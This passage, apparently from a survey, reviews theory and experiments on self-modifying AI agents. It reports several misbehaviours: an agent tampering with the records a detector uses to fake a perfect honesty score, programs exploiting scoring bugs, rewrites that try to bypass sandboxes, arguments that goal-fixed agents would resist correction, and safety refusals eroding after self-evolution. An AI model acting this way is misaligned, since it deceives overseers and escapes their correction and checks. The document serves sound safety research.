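2. Suppose T also proves □φ → φ. Together with step 1, this gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. T has now proved ψ.
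3. Since T has proved ψ, it can prove □ψ. With □ψ → φ from step 2, it proves φ.

The obstacle affects a Gödel machine whenever justifying a rewrite requires trusting proofs that the new code will produce later. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such a machine cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound. It can still make changes whose effects it proves directly, such as adopting the faster sorting tool.

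One way around the problem is to give each successor a weaker proof system that its predecessor can prove sound, but the agent then loses some reasoning power with every rewrite. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, so that a successor can think but not act on its own authority. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and proposes two that do not. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers estimates that new arguments can overturn. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to an estimator that reasons this way, so such an estimator might be able to trust itself.

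The Löbian obstacle is a problem for designers who want each version of an agent to prove that the next is safe, indefinitely. They can avoid much of the difficulty by keeping the gate's rules fixed and outside the agent, but then they have to trust those rules. The obstacle doesn't stop LLM agents from modifying themselves, because they don't prove that their actions are safe.

### Three ways of valuing a self-modification

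Even an agent with a perfect proof searcher could ruin itself if it evaluated changes to itself in the wrong way. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an agent that plays chess by sending text commands and receives a reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can also send a command that changes its utility function to "return 1", which gives every situation the highest possible score. Whether it uses the command depends on how it values the future.

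A **hedonistic** agent scores each future situation with whatever utility function it will have at that time. An **ignorant** agent uses its current utility function but assumes that it will keep choosing actions as it does now, even after modifying itself. A **realistic** agent also uses its current utility function but accounts for the fact that it will act differently after modifying itself.

Suppose the service agent can make the same change. It currently earns a utility of 0.8 a day, out of a possible 1, by settling complaints well. It gives each day 0.9 times the weight of the day before, so carrying on unchanged has a value of 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 8. If it changes its utility function to "return 1", it will do its job properly today, but from tomorrow it will have no reason to, and will earn only 0.1 a day by the original function.

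| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of switching to "return 1" | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.09 + …) = 1.7 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent gives itself the maximum score forever. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it might switch by accident. Only the realistic agent recognises that switching would leave the shop's complaints unresolved.

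Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases its expected value. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition. Their agent may still modify itself, for instance to run faster, but only in ways that are no worse by its original utility function.

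The theorem assumes that the agent plans perfectly, knows what each modification will do and has a utility function that doesn't directly reward or punish modification. It doesn't rule out other forms of cheating. A realistic chess agent would not change its utility function, but it might alter the chess program to report a win after every game.

### When keeping a goal means resisting correction

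A realistic agent is much easier to control if its designers have specified the goal correctly, because they can foresee what all its later versions will aim for. But the same property makes a mistake in the goal harder to correct. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that designers may want to change a badly specified utility function, and that the agent "will resist such changes".

Suppose the service agent's function counts star ratings, and the shop plans to replace it with one that also counts the cost of refunds. The corrected agent would refund fewer people and earn only 5 by the old function, compared with 8 now. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the shop will make the correction, the agent's expected value by the old function is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4. By that function, it would be worth accepting a loss of up to 0.6 to prevent the correction. This is true even if the agent doesn't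 dislike its designers or care about its own survival.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) develops this argument for any agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. For such an agent, the possibility of an override lowers the expected value of nearly any goal. Clark argues that even a goal of protecting human welfare is only a partial safeguard. It rules out killing the people who can override the agent, but the agent could make itself indispensable to them or influence them so that they never override it. The shop's agent might write such reassuring nightly reports that the staff stop checking it.

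This shows that the agent has an incentive to resist, but not that it will. Resistance may be impossible, or the agent may lose more by resisting than it gains. Clark also identifies agents to which the argument does not apply. An agent that is unsure of its goal may welcome correction as information about what it should be doing. If the service agent thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the shop's correction would gain it 3 and a 30 per cent chance that it would lose 3, correction would be worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2 on average, so the agent would have reason to allow it. Another proposal gives agents incomplete preferences, so that they do not rank every pair of outcomes and the calculation above does not apply.

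It is unclear how well these results describe LLM agents. Designers train them to follow instructions, including instructions to stop, and may never give them an explicit utility function. Clark considers it an open question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues is strong evidence about what a perfect maximiser would do, but only weak evidence about an agent that revises its instructions because it was prompted to.

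### How small errors can grow

No real agent plans perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examine how small mistakes by an agent affect the result of Everitt and colleagues. They use the same model of self-modification and study an "ε-optimiser", an agent whose choices have an expected utility within ε of the best it could achieve.

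Let γ be the discount factor, which was 0.9 in the example above. After t steps, the expected loss can be as large as

min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

The second term is the most utility that any agent could lose. The first arises because the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ at step t is a loss of only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ when valued at step 1, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε today can accept a change that causes a much larger loss later.

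With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is about 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45. By step 67 it reaches 10, the most the agent can lose. A more short-sighted agent can deteriorate faster, and with γ = 0.5 it could lose everything by step 9. The possible loss doesn't grow this way for an equally imperfect agent that can't modify itself.

Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous than mistaken choices. If the agent plans perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs. Errors in the agent's beliefs about the world, or in its discount factor, don't build up through self-modification either. Such an agent keeps pursuing a slightly wrong goal, or the right goal with slightly wrong information, but it has no reason to make itself worse by its own standards.

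These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues construct agents that come close to the limit, but they don't claim that a typical agent would. They also assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it, so their model doesn't cover a shop that compares its agent with the original version every week and restores the original when necessary. The result does show that drift can become severe even if every decision to change looks nearly optimal to the agent at the time, so a gate that checks only for this would not be enough.

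### The utility–learning tension

A self-modifying agent can also go wrong by changing faster than its evidence justifies. A change may raise the agent's score on the examples it has seen but weaken the conditions it needs to learn from examples. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the "utility–learning tension" in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

They measure an agent's flexibility by its VC dimension, a standard measure in machine learning theory. It is the largest number of examples for which the available rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. If the service agent uses a polynomial of degree d in one number, such as the item's price, to separate honest claims from false ones, its VC dimension is d + 1. With degree 9, the agent can fit any pattern of answers for ten claims at different prices, even one chosen by coin tosses, so a perfect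 score on those ten claims is no evidence that it will judge an eleventh correctly.

Now suppose the agent raises the degree by one whenever this improves its score. Each change looks sensible, but without a limit on the degree, the agent can eventually fit any finite set of claims. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps a general guarantee of learnability, known as PAC learnability, if and only if the VC dimension of all the rules it could reach, taken together, stays below some finite limit. The guarantee means that enough examples will probably bring the agent close to the best available rule, whatever the pattern in the data.

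It matters that the sets are taken together, because checking the flexibility of each version separately can miss how flexible the agent is overall. A set containing a single rule has a VC dimension of 0, because it can produce only one pattern of yes and no answers. But ten claims have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, and if an agent can move among 1,024 single-rule sets, one for each pattern, their combined dimension is 10.

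#### The two-gate rule

To keep an agent within the limit, Wang and colleagues propose that each change pass two gates. The capacity gate requires the new rules to belong to a family that the designer fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K. The validation gate requires a sufficient improvement on a separate set of test examples:

new test error ≤ old test error − (2ε + τ)

Here ε is the largest likely difference between the test error and the true error, and τ is the minimum reduction in true error. If ε is 3 percentage points, τ is 1 point and the old test error is 20 per cent, the new test error must be 13 per cent or lower. In the worst case, the old version's true error was 17 per cent and the new version's is 16 per cent, a fall of one point. This requirement also limits the number of changes. If the true error starts at 20 per cent and the best rule in the family has an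 error of 5 per cent, the agent can make at most 15 changes.

This can require many test examples. The margin ε is proportional to √((K + log(1/δ)) / n), where n is the number of test examples and δ is the accepted chance that the margin fails. If the constant of proportionality were 1, a margin of 3 percentage points with δ = 0.05 would need about 14,400 examples for K = 10 and about 114,000 for K = 100.

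#### How far the result applies

The theorem assumes that all examples come independently from one fixed source. Customers' claims are unlikely to meet this condition, since customers may start making different claims once they learn how the agent treats them. K is also hard to calculate for an agent that combines a language model, a memory and tools it has written. Wang and colleagues recognise that finding a usable measure is an open problem. A large model is already so flexible that a cap based on a few thousand conversations might well exclude the agent before it made any changes. The rule seems more practical for a small component, such as a classifier that flags suspicious claims.

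An agent may still learn well after losing the guarantee. Wang and colleagues note that modern neural networks often perform well on new data despite being extremely flexible. Their proof that an agent will keep modifying itself until it loses learnability requires a utility function that directly rewards greater capacity, which few designers would choose. Learnability also doesn't ensure safety, because an agent can efficiently learn to do something harmful.

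The rule works only if the agent cannot weaken it. An agent that gains utility by loosening the capacity limit has a reason to do so, and a second gate protecting the first would need protection too. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress. They suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to a gate to preserve the same limit.

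### Whether the agent can still learn from correction

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that, to be safe, a self-modifying agent must behave acceptably now and also remain "teachable". An agent is teachable if, after any sequence of changes it is allowed to make, it can still take in new information from people and apply it beyond the examples they give.

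An agent could lose this ability in three ways. It could discard the concepts it needs to understand a correction, give corrections less weight when it learns, or start rejecting changes that would make it easier to teach. Suppose the service agent learns from both customer ratings and staff corrections, and gradually reduces the weight on corrections from 1 to 0.01. It would still process every correction and its ratings could keep rising, but the staff would need about 100 times as many corrections to have the same effect.

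Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy experiment. They trained two versions of a classifier on artificial data, stopping one when its "step mass" (the sum of its learning-rate steps) reached 2.40 and letting the other continue to 5.76. The two were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, at 0.917 and 0.915. The researchers then gave each version the same limited correction and measured how much its accuracy improved on correction examples it had not seen.

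| Version | Step mass | Accuracy after correction | Gain from correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the limit | 2.40 | 0.6294 ± 0.0436 | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 |
| Just past the limit | 2.56 | 0.6270 ± 0.0436 | 0.0047 ± 0.0038 |
| Continued | 5.76 | 0.6199 ± 0.0408 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |

The average gain fell by about 12 per cent, from 0.50 to 0.44 percentage points. But the range for the last version (0.11 to 0.77 percentage points) lies entirely within the range for the first (0.11 to 0.89), and the difference between the averages is less than a fifth of either ± figure. These figures alone don't establish a consistent decline, though a run-by-run comparison might reveal one.

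The classifier in the experiment also didn't choose to continue training or change how it learned, as a self-modifying agent might, and no language model was involved. Wang and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration, not as evidence about deployed systems. Experiments that measure whether LLM agents still refuse harmful requests provide stronger evidence that self-modification can undo safety training.

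### Whether hard constraints are enough

Wang and colleagues agree that hard constraints, such as limits on an agent's actions, are often the safest immediate defence, because they reduce the damage an agent can do now. But they argue that constraints don't remove the need for teachability. Control "is not a closure property under self-modification", meaning that an agent that satisfies a constraint today may not stay controllable after it changes. It could follow every rule while altering the parts of itself that interpret rules and learn from feedback. The constraints would still block certain actions, but designers might be unable to teach the agent anything new when laws, goals or circumstances changed.

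This reply is convincing for constraints that the agent has to interpret. If the shop tells the agent to make exceptions for bereaved customers, the agent has to learn what the new rule means, because a payment limit can't enforce it. The reply is much less convincing for constraints outside the agent, since the shop can lower its refund cap from €50 to €30 in the payment system without teaching the agent anything.

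Wang and colleagues also pay little attention to replacing an agent that has stopped learning. They warn that more feedback may not rescue it, but designers can roll an agent back even if it can no longer learn. If its weights are fixed and its instructions are in a text file, designers can restore last month's file or write a new one. The ability to learn probably matters more when the agent changes its own weights, or when it has learned so much that the shop would lose too much useful information by going back.

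The proposed remedies are themselves partly hard constraints. Wang and colleagues want a gate to reject any change that lowers an agent's response to correction below a set level, and a reserve of learning capacity that ordinary optimisation cannot use up. Like the two gates, this one needs protection from the agent. To measure the response, designers could apply a fixed set of corrections after each change. The shop might give a copy of its agent the same 20 corrected conversations every month, then count how many of 100 new conversations the copy handles correctly.

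## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

Since 2023, several research teams have let LLM agents edit their own programs and measured whether the new versions work better. Each new version attempts some test problems, and its score helps determine which version to build on next. Unlike the Gödel machine, these agents don't have to prove anything about a change.

The idea is older than LLMs. EURISKO, a program from the 1980s, could modify and test its own rules of thumb for solving problems. Ren and colleagues point out that its success depended heavily on its user, who judged the results and removed unproductive rules. The recent systems replace most of this work with an automatic score, so an agent can go through dozens of versions before anyone reads them.

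### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a piece of code, they could run it on itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here L is the language model, and Iₜ₋₁ is the current improver, which appears twice because it is applied to its own code. The score û is the average quality of the solutions an improver produces for a set of other problems.

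With GPT-4, average results on a pattern-finding problem rose over the first three rounds. One of the resulting improvers also beat the original on five other problems. On 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, it scored 75.1 per cent, compared with 21.2 per cent for the original. With GPT-3.5, average performance fell, and only three of 25 runs raised the score by at least 3 per cent.

Zelikman and colleagues don't consider this full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself never changed. But the improver could rewrite the procedure that produced the next improver, which many later systems could not do.

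### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that can edit its own source code. The first version had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system keeps an archive of versions and repeats these steps:

1. It chooses a parent from the archive. Versions with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every version has some chance.
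2. Following a fixed prompt, a language model examines the parent's code and its logs from a test task, and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise, the system discards it.

Promising children then attempt more tasks, which gives a more reliable score. But a child doesn't need to outscore its parent to stay in the archive. In the main run, the line of descent that led to the best agent included two children, at iterations 4 and 56, that did worse than their parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have ended that line at iteration 4.

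Each run produced one new agent in each of 80 iterations. The agents edited themselves using Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a 2024 model whose weights did not change. The agents worked on two benchmarks, SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. To solve the problems, they used the same Claude model for SWE-bench and OpenAI's o3-mini for Polyglot. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

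The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark. In 2025, the SWE-bench result was comparable to that of the best open-source agent whose score the benchmark's organisers had reproduced. The Polyglot gain was larger, from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent, on the 50 tasks that the system used to compare agents. Gains normally shrink somewhat on new tasks, because the highest scorer among many agents has usually also been a little lucky. The SWE-bench figure may also be somewhat too high, because it comes from tasks that guided the search.

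Zhang and colleagues ran three restricted versions to find out which parts of the design mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the latest working version is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

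Without the archive, the agent made almost no progress, because one bad edit made all later edits harder. Self-improvement mattered less, since the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points when the unchanged starting agent wrote every edit, compared with 30 for the full system. Those 19 points didn't depend on the agent getting better at editing itself. The rest of the gain is probably a real effect. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap.

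Many of the successful edits were changes a human engineer might have made. The agent gave itself a tool for viewing selected lines and replacing exact strings of text. It also began making several attempts at a task and asking a model to pick the best one. Some of these edits also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench solved 59.5 per cent of that benchmark's tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0 per cent. But the agent developed on Polyglot hardly helped the same model, which went from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent.

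### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite the code it uses to make changes to itself, but not the prompt used to decide what to change. It also depends on the agent's task being coding, the same skill it uses to modify itself, because an agent that became better at writing poetry wouldn't necessarily become better at editing its own program.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the fixed prompt. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program. The meta agent can also rewrite itself, so the procedure for proposing changes can change too. The meta agent's first instruction is just to modify any part of the codebase. The archive works much as before.

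On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. The team also tried two tasks other than editing software: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on new test tasks over five runs. For paper review, a perfect score is 1.

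| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Most of the rise from 0 to 0.710 in paper review came from learning to give a valid answer, and the rest came from judging papers better than chance. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and a version that accepted 99 per cent of papers scored 0.49. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant on either task, but they matched it without an engineer rewriting the prompt for each new kind of work.

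Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements in general by moving them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0, compared with 0.620 for the transferred ones. Transferring only the task agents gave 0.100, so most of the benefit came from the meta agents.

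This is good evidence that the procedure for making changes had improved, at least for tasks of this sort, but much weaker evidence that such improvements keep accelerating. After 200 iterations, the full system reached 0.640 with the transferred hyperagents and 0.610 from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience may have given the agents a head start without raising the level they could eventually reach. The scores also levelled off within a few hundred iterations.

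### What the agents could not change

Hyperagents could edit most of the scaffold:

- the prompts and the code that interprets the model's answers
- the tools
- memory and logging
- error handling and the order of steps
- the number and arrangement of calls to the model

In the main experiments, the agents could not edit the model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of iterations or the rule for choosing parents. Each iteration also had a time limit. Zhang and colleagues fixed these parts for safety, to stop agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable. They accept that any real system has some fixed boundary, but they want future systems to push it outwards, eventually as far as the hardware.

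The rule for choosing parents is a short formula. Agent i's chance of selection is proportional to

sᵢ / (1 + nᵢ), where sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − m)))

Here αᵢ is the agent's score, m is the average of the three highest scores in the archive, and nᵢ is the number of working children the agent already has. Suppose an archive contains three agents: one with a score of 0.5 and four working children, one with a score of 0.4 and one working child, and one with a score of 0.3 and no working children. Their chances of being chosen as the parent are about 22, 38 and 40 per cent. The weakest agent is the most likely to be chosen because it has no working children.

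In a preliminary trial, the team also let the agents rewrite this rule, starting from random choice. The newest agent in the archive supplied the rule for the whole system. Averaged over paper review and robot rewards, the best agents scored 0.428 with random choice throughout, 0.491 with an editable rule and 0.532 with the human-written formula. None of these differences was statistically significant. In every run, the agents quickly wrote versions of a well-known method that gives a bonus to rarely tried options, then added so many refinements that the rule became complicated and sensitive.

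The trial measured performance but not whether the system became harder to control. It does expose a possible weakness, because if the newest agent sets the rule for all the others, one badly written version can misdirect the search until a later version replaces it.

The next table applies Händler's levels to the three systems. The placements are an interpretation of Händler's definitions, not ratings by Händler or by the teams that built the systems.

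| Part of the system | Self-Taught Optimizer | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks and writing changes | Self-organising | Self-organising | Self-organising |
| Deciding what to change | Self-organising | Static | Self-organising |
| Choosing which version to build on | Self-organising | Static | Static, but self-organising in the trial |
| Testing and scoring | Static | Static | Static |

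Some of these placements are debatable. The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed prompt lets the model propose almost any feature, so another rater might call that part adaptive. The Self-Taught Optimizer, the oldest and simplest of the three, is rated the most self-organising because its improver contains the code that picks the winner. Users could not adjust any of the systems, so all three roughly fit what Händler calls bounded autonomy, in which agents organise themselves within limits that only the designer can set.

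### Later systems

Several groups extended this work in 2026. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the evidence agents use to decide on each edit. An agent can compare its own attempts at several tasks, or study how an agent from another line of descent handled the same task, instead of looking at one failure at a time.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system in which the evaluator can change too. It argues that a fixed test eventually becomes too easy and that agents can learn to exploit its flaws. A new evaluator can replace the current one only after being checked against correct answers that don't depend on any evaluator. The designer therefore keeps those answers constant instead of the test.

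Scores have risen well beyond those of 2025. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a system using a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that solved 78.3 per cent of a 60-task selection from SWE-bench and 93.3 per cent of Polyglot tasks. The models and task selections differ too much to tell how much of the rise came from better self-modification methods.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the approach to an agent that does AI research, such as training models and designing algorithms. Their system, AIDE², grades each new version on data withheld from that version and always builds on the best one so far. In eight days, it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent equalled or beat a version that engineers had developed over two years. All five researchers work for Weco AI, which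 makes the agent.

In that run, the engineers' version proposed all the rewrites. The team then tested whether a self-improved agent would propose better ones. After three runs each, the average grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' version, too close to establish a difference. As with Hyperagents, there is evidence that the agent improves, but not yet that its improvements speed up further improvement.

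### Higher scores without the work

Since a score determines which versions survive, an edit that exploits a flaw in the scoring can spread as easily as a real improvement. In an early test of the Self-Taught Optimizer, one program achieved an "accuracy" of more than 1,000 per cent because it returned its answers in a form that the scoring code wasn't written to handle, and the code miscounted them. The selection step would favour such a program whether or not it was written to cheat.

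Limits on resources gave a similar result. Zelikman and colleagues at first included limits on the number of model calls in the improver's instructions but did not strictly enforce them. Most of the early programs stayed within the limits. But those that did not scored higher, so the improver selected them, and later versions often dropped the instructions for simplicity. By Chen and colleagues' formula, stronger selection raises risk in this situation.

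The researchers also asked for 10,000 separate rewrites of the improver and counted those that appeared to bypass the sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code. The rate was 0.42 per cent for GPT-4 and 0.12 per cent for GPT-3.5. The rates were slightly, though not significantly, higher with an explicit warning. Even rates this low make a written prohibition a poor substitute for an enforced one.

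The clearest case comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run a program's tests and they had all passed, when it had not run anything. Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix this fault and scored each agent from 0 to 2, using a detector that compared what the model wrote with records of the tools it had used.

After 150 iterations, one agent had scored 1.67 out of 2.0 by honest means, which included keeping better records and removing false claims from its output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but it had not fixed the fault. It had tampered with the records that the detector relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing wrong. The agent did this without seeing the detector's code. Hiding the code from agents made such tampering less common but did not prevent it.

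The shop's service agent could do much the same if it kept its own complaints log. A manager who judged it by the number of complaints might see a perfect record because the agent had stopped writing them down. To bound an agent, the designer must therefore both fix the evaluator and protect the evidence it uses.

It is hard to say how often this happens. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) had an AI model inspect published runs. The model flagged at least one improper edit in most iterations of both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. However, their broad definition of an improper edit includes faults such as incomplete or wrongly attributed records, so the result does not measure how often agents cheat.

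Selection doesn't always make the problem worse. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often their agents sped up a small program in an isolated test without a matching benefit in real use. The rate fell from 55 per cent for the first agent to 32 per cent for the last; the rate for the engineers' version was 39 per cent. These percentages come from only 38 cases, and the researchers don't know which edits were responsible. One plausible cause is a line the system added to its prompts, reminding the model that it will be scored on hidden data.

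The same agent also repaired a faulty scoring script that gave no credit for a whole set of tests if one failed. The researchers note that the agent fixed the flaw instead of exploiting it. But an agent that can repair a scoring script can presumably also change one to favour itself, so designers would want to know about both kinds of edit.

### Control inside and outside the sandbox

These experiments show that designers can let an agent rewrite nearly all of its scaffold while keeping the model, the tests and the computing environment fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents ran in sandboxes with time limits and limited network access. The agents in Hyperagents ran in containers with no general access to outside networks and never saw the final test tasks. Neither team reports an agent escaping these restrictions.

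The results are less encouraging about whether people can predict the effects of an edit. Only 51.3 per cent of the agents produced in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run could still edit code, though every edit was meant as an improvement. In one Hyperagents run, version 55 accepted 25 per cent of research papers and version 66 accepted 94 per cent. In its notes, the system attributed the change to phrases such as "critical yet fair" in the revised prompt. That explanation may be wrong, but someone reading the new wording would probably not have predicted such a large change in behaviour.

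Finding and undoing a change was much easier. The archives preserve each version's code, so researchers can compare a child with its parent or return to an ancestor. With frozen weights, restoring the old files restores the whole agent. But the agent can still be hard to understand. AIDE²'s final version contains a rule for choosing among its solutions that never altered a choice in the test runs, and Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which of its other parts are useful.

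The Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* papers both use the phrase "human oversight", but people also had a smaller role in these experiments than it might suggest. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, software tested every change and decided whether to keep it. The researchers monitored performance and code changes, but the changes did not need their approval. They suggest that a future system might include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it.

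Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they produced. This is reassuring about the experiment but is weak evidence about agents in ordinary use. An agent that only solves programming exercises in a sealed container has no customers to mislead, no money to spend and no private data to leak, and no one outside tries to manipulate it. If it makes a harmful edit, the researchers can delete the agent.

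The underlying models matter as well. A 2024 model may have missed flaws in its tests that a newer one would find. GPT-4 tried to bypass its sandbox more often than the weaker GPT-3.5, although two models are too few to establish a trend. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers are confident that their work was never unsafe but think larger versions could be. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues warn that agents may eventually change faster than people can audit them, and that safeguards like theirs could become strained or infeasible.

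The benchmarks also measure only some of what a designer cares about. Suppose an edit made a coding agent 2 per cent better at fixing bugs but much more willing to write malicious software. SWE-bench would measure the improvement but not the change in willingness, because none of its tasks includes a request that an agent should refuse. Someone has to test directly for this kind of loss of safety, which other researchers have found in agents that train on their own output.

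## Experiments on whether safe behaviour survives self-modification

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request to write a program that steals passwords. To test whether an agent's refusals survive self-modification, researchers give it a fixed set of harmful requests, let it modify itself while it does ordinary work, and then repeat the requests. Some researchers report the refusal rate, the share of requests the agent declines, and others report the attack success rate, the share it successfully carries out. The two can add up to less than 100 per cent, because an agent may try to comply and fail.

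### Losses in all four parts of an agent

Shao and colleagues tested agents that changed their memory, workflow, tools or weights. They call an unintended change for the worse "misevolution".

SE-Agent, a coding agent running on the 2025 model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through three rounds of SWE-bench problems and recorded in its memory strategies that had helped. Its weights did not change. Before these rounds, it refused 99.4 per cent of the requests in RedCode-Gen, a collection of requests for malicious code. With the strategies in its input, it refused 54.4 per cent. The attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, so with the strategies the agent neither refused nor succeeded in about a quarter of cases.

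In another test, seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with feedback on each action. Given 40 new cases, the models often repeated actions that had earned good feedback. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a patient with a gunshot wound. On average, 71.8 per cent of answers were unsafe, compared with none when the models had no records. Because the researchers wrote the records, the test shows that models can follow misleading memories but does not measure how often agents form them.

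AFlow had 20 rounds to improve a one-step workflow for small programming exercises. The best version made three separate attempts at each exercise and selected one. The refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent and the attack success rate rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent, although nothing about the workflow looks dangerous. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step favoured detailed answers. For example, it selected a program that really contacted an attacker's server over a harmless simulation that only printed a message.

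Eight models each faced 25 pairs of tasks that tested how safely they wrote and used their own tools. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second made a carelessly written tool dangerous. For example, an agent might write a program that unpacks archive files, then receive an archive designed to write files outside the chosen folder. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases, with rates ranging from 56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 per cent for GPT-4o. Slightly more than half of the unsafe cases involved a flawed tool, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

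The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The highest refusal rate was only 7.3 per cent.

Neither tool experiment compares an agent before and after self-modification. An agent that wrote a new unpacking program for every job might make the same mistake just as often. The 65.5 per cent is good evidence that agents save and reuse unsafe tools, but it doesn't show that the agents became less safe.

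Every model that Shao and colleagues tested, including models trained with Absolute Zero, became less safe after its weights were trained on data it had generated. SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, trains on tasks related to its own recent failures. After training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided. Its rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) identifies this as the only screen-based result in a literature otherwise about text and code.

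### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

To see how these losses develop, Shao and colleagues retrained two small models with Absolute Zero for 200 steps, tested them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually.

A simulated customer-service agent that stored memories behaved very differently. The researchers ran it for 100 rounds of conversations and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. Essentially the same thing happened to the online shop's service agent when it saved its note recommending refunds.

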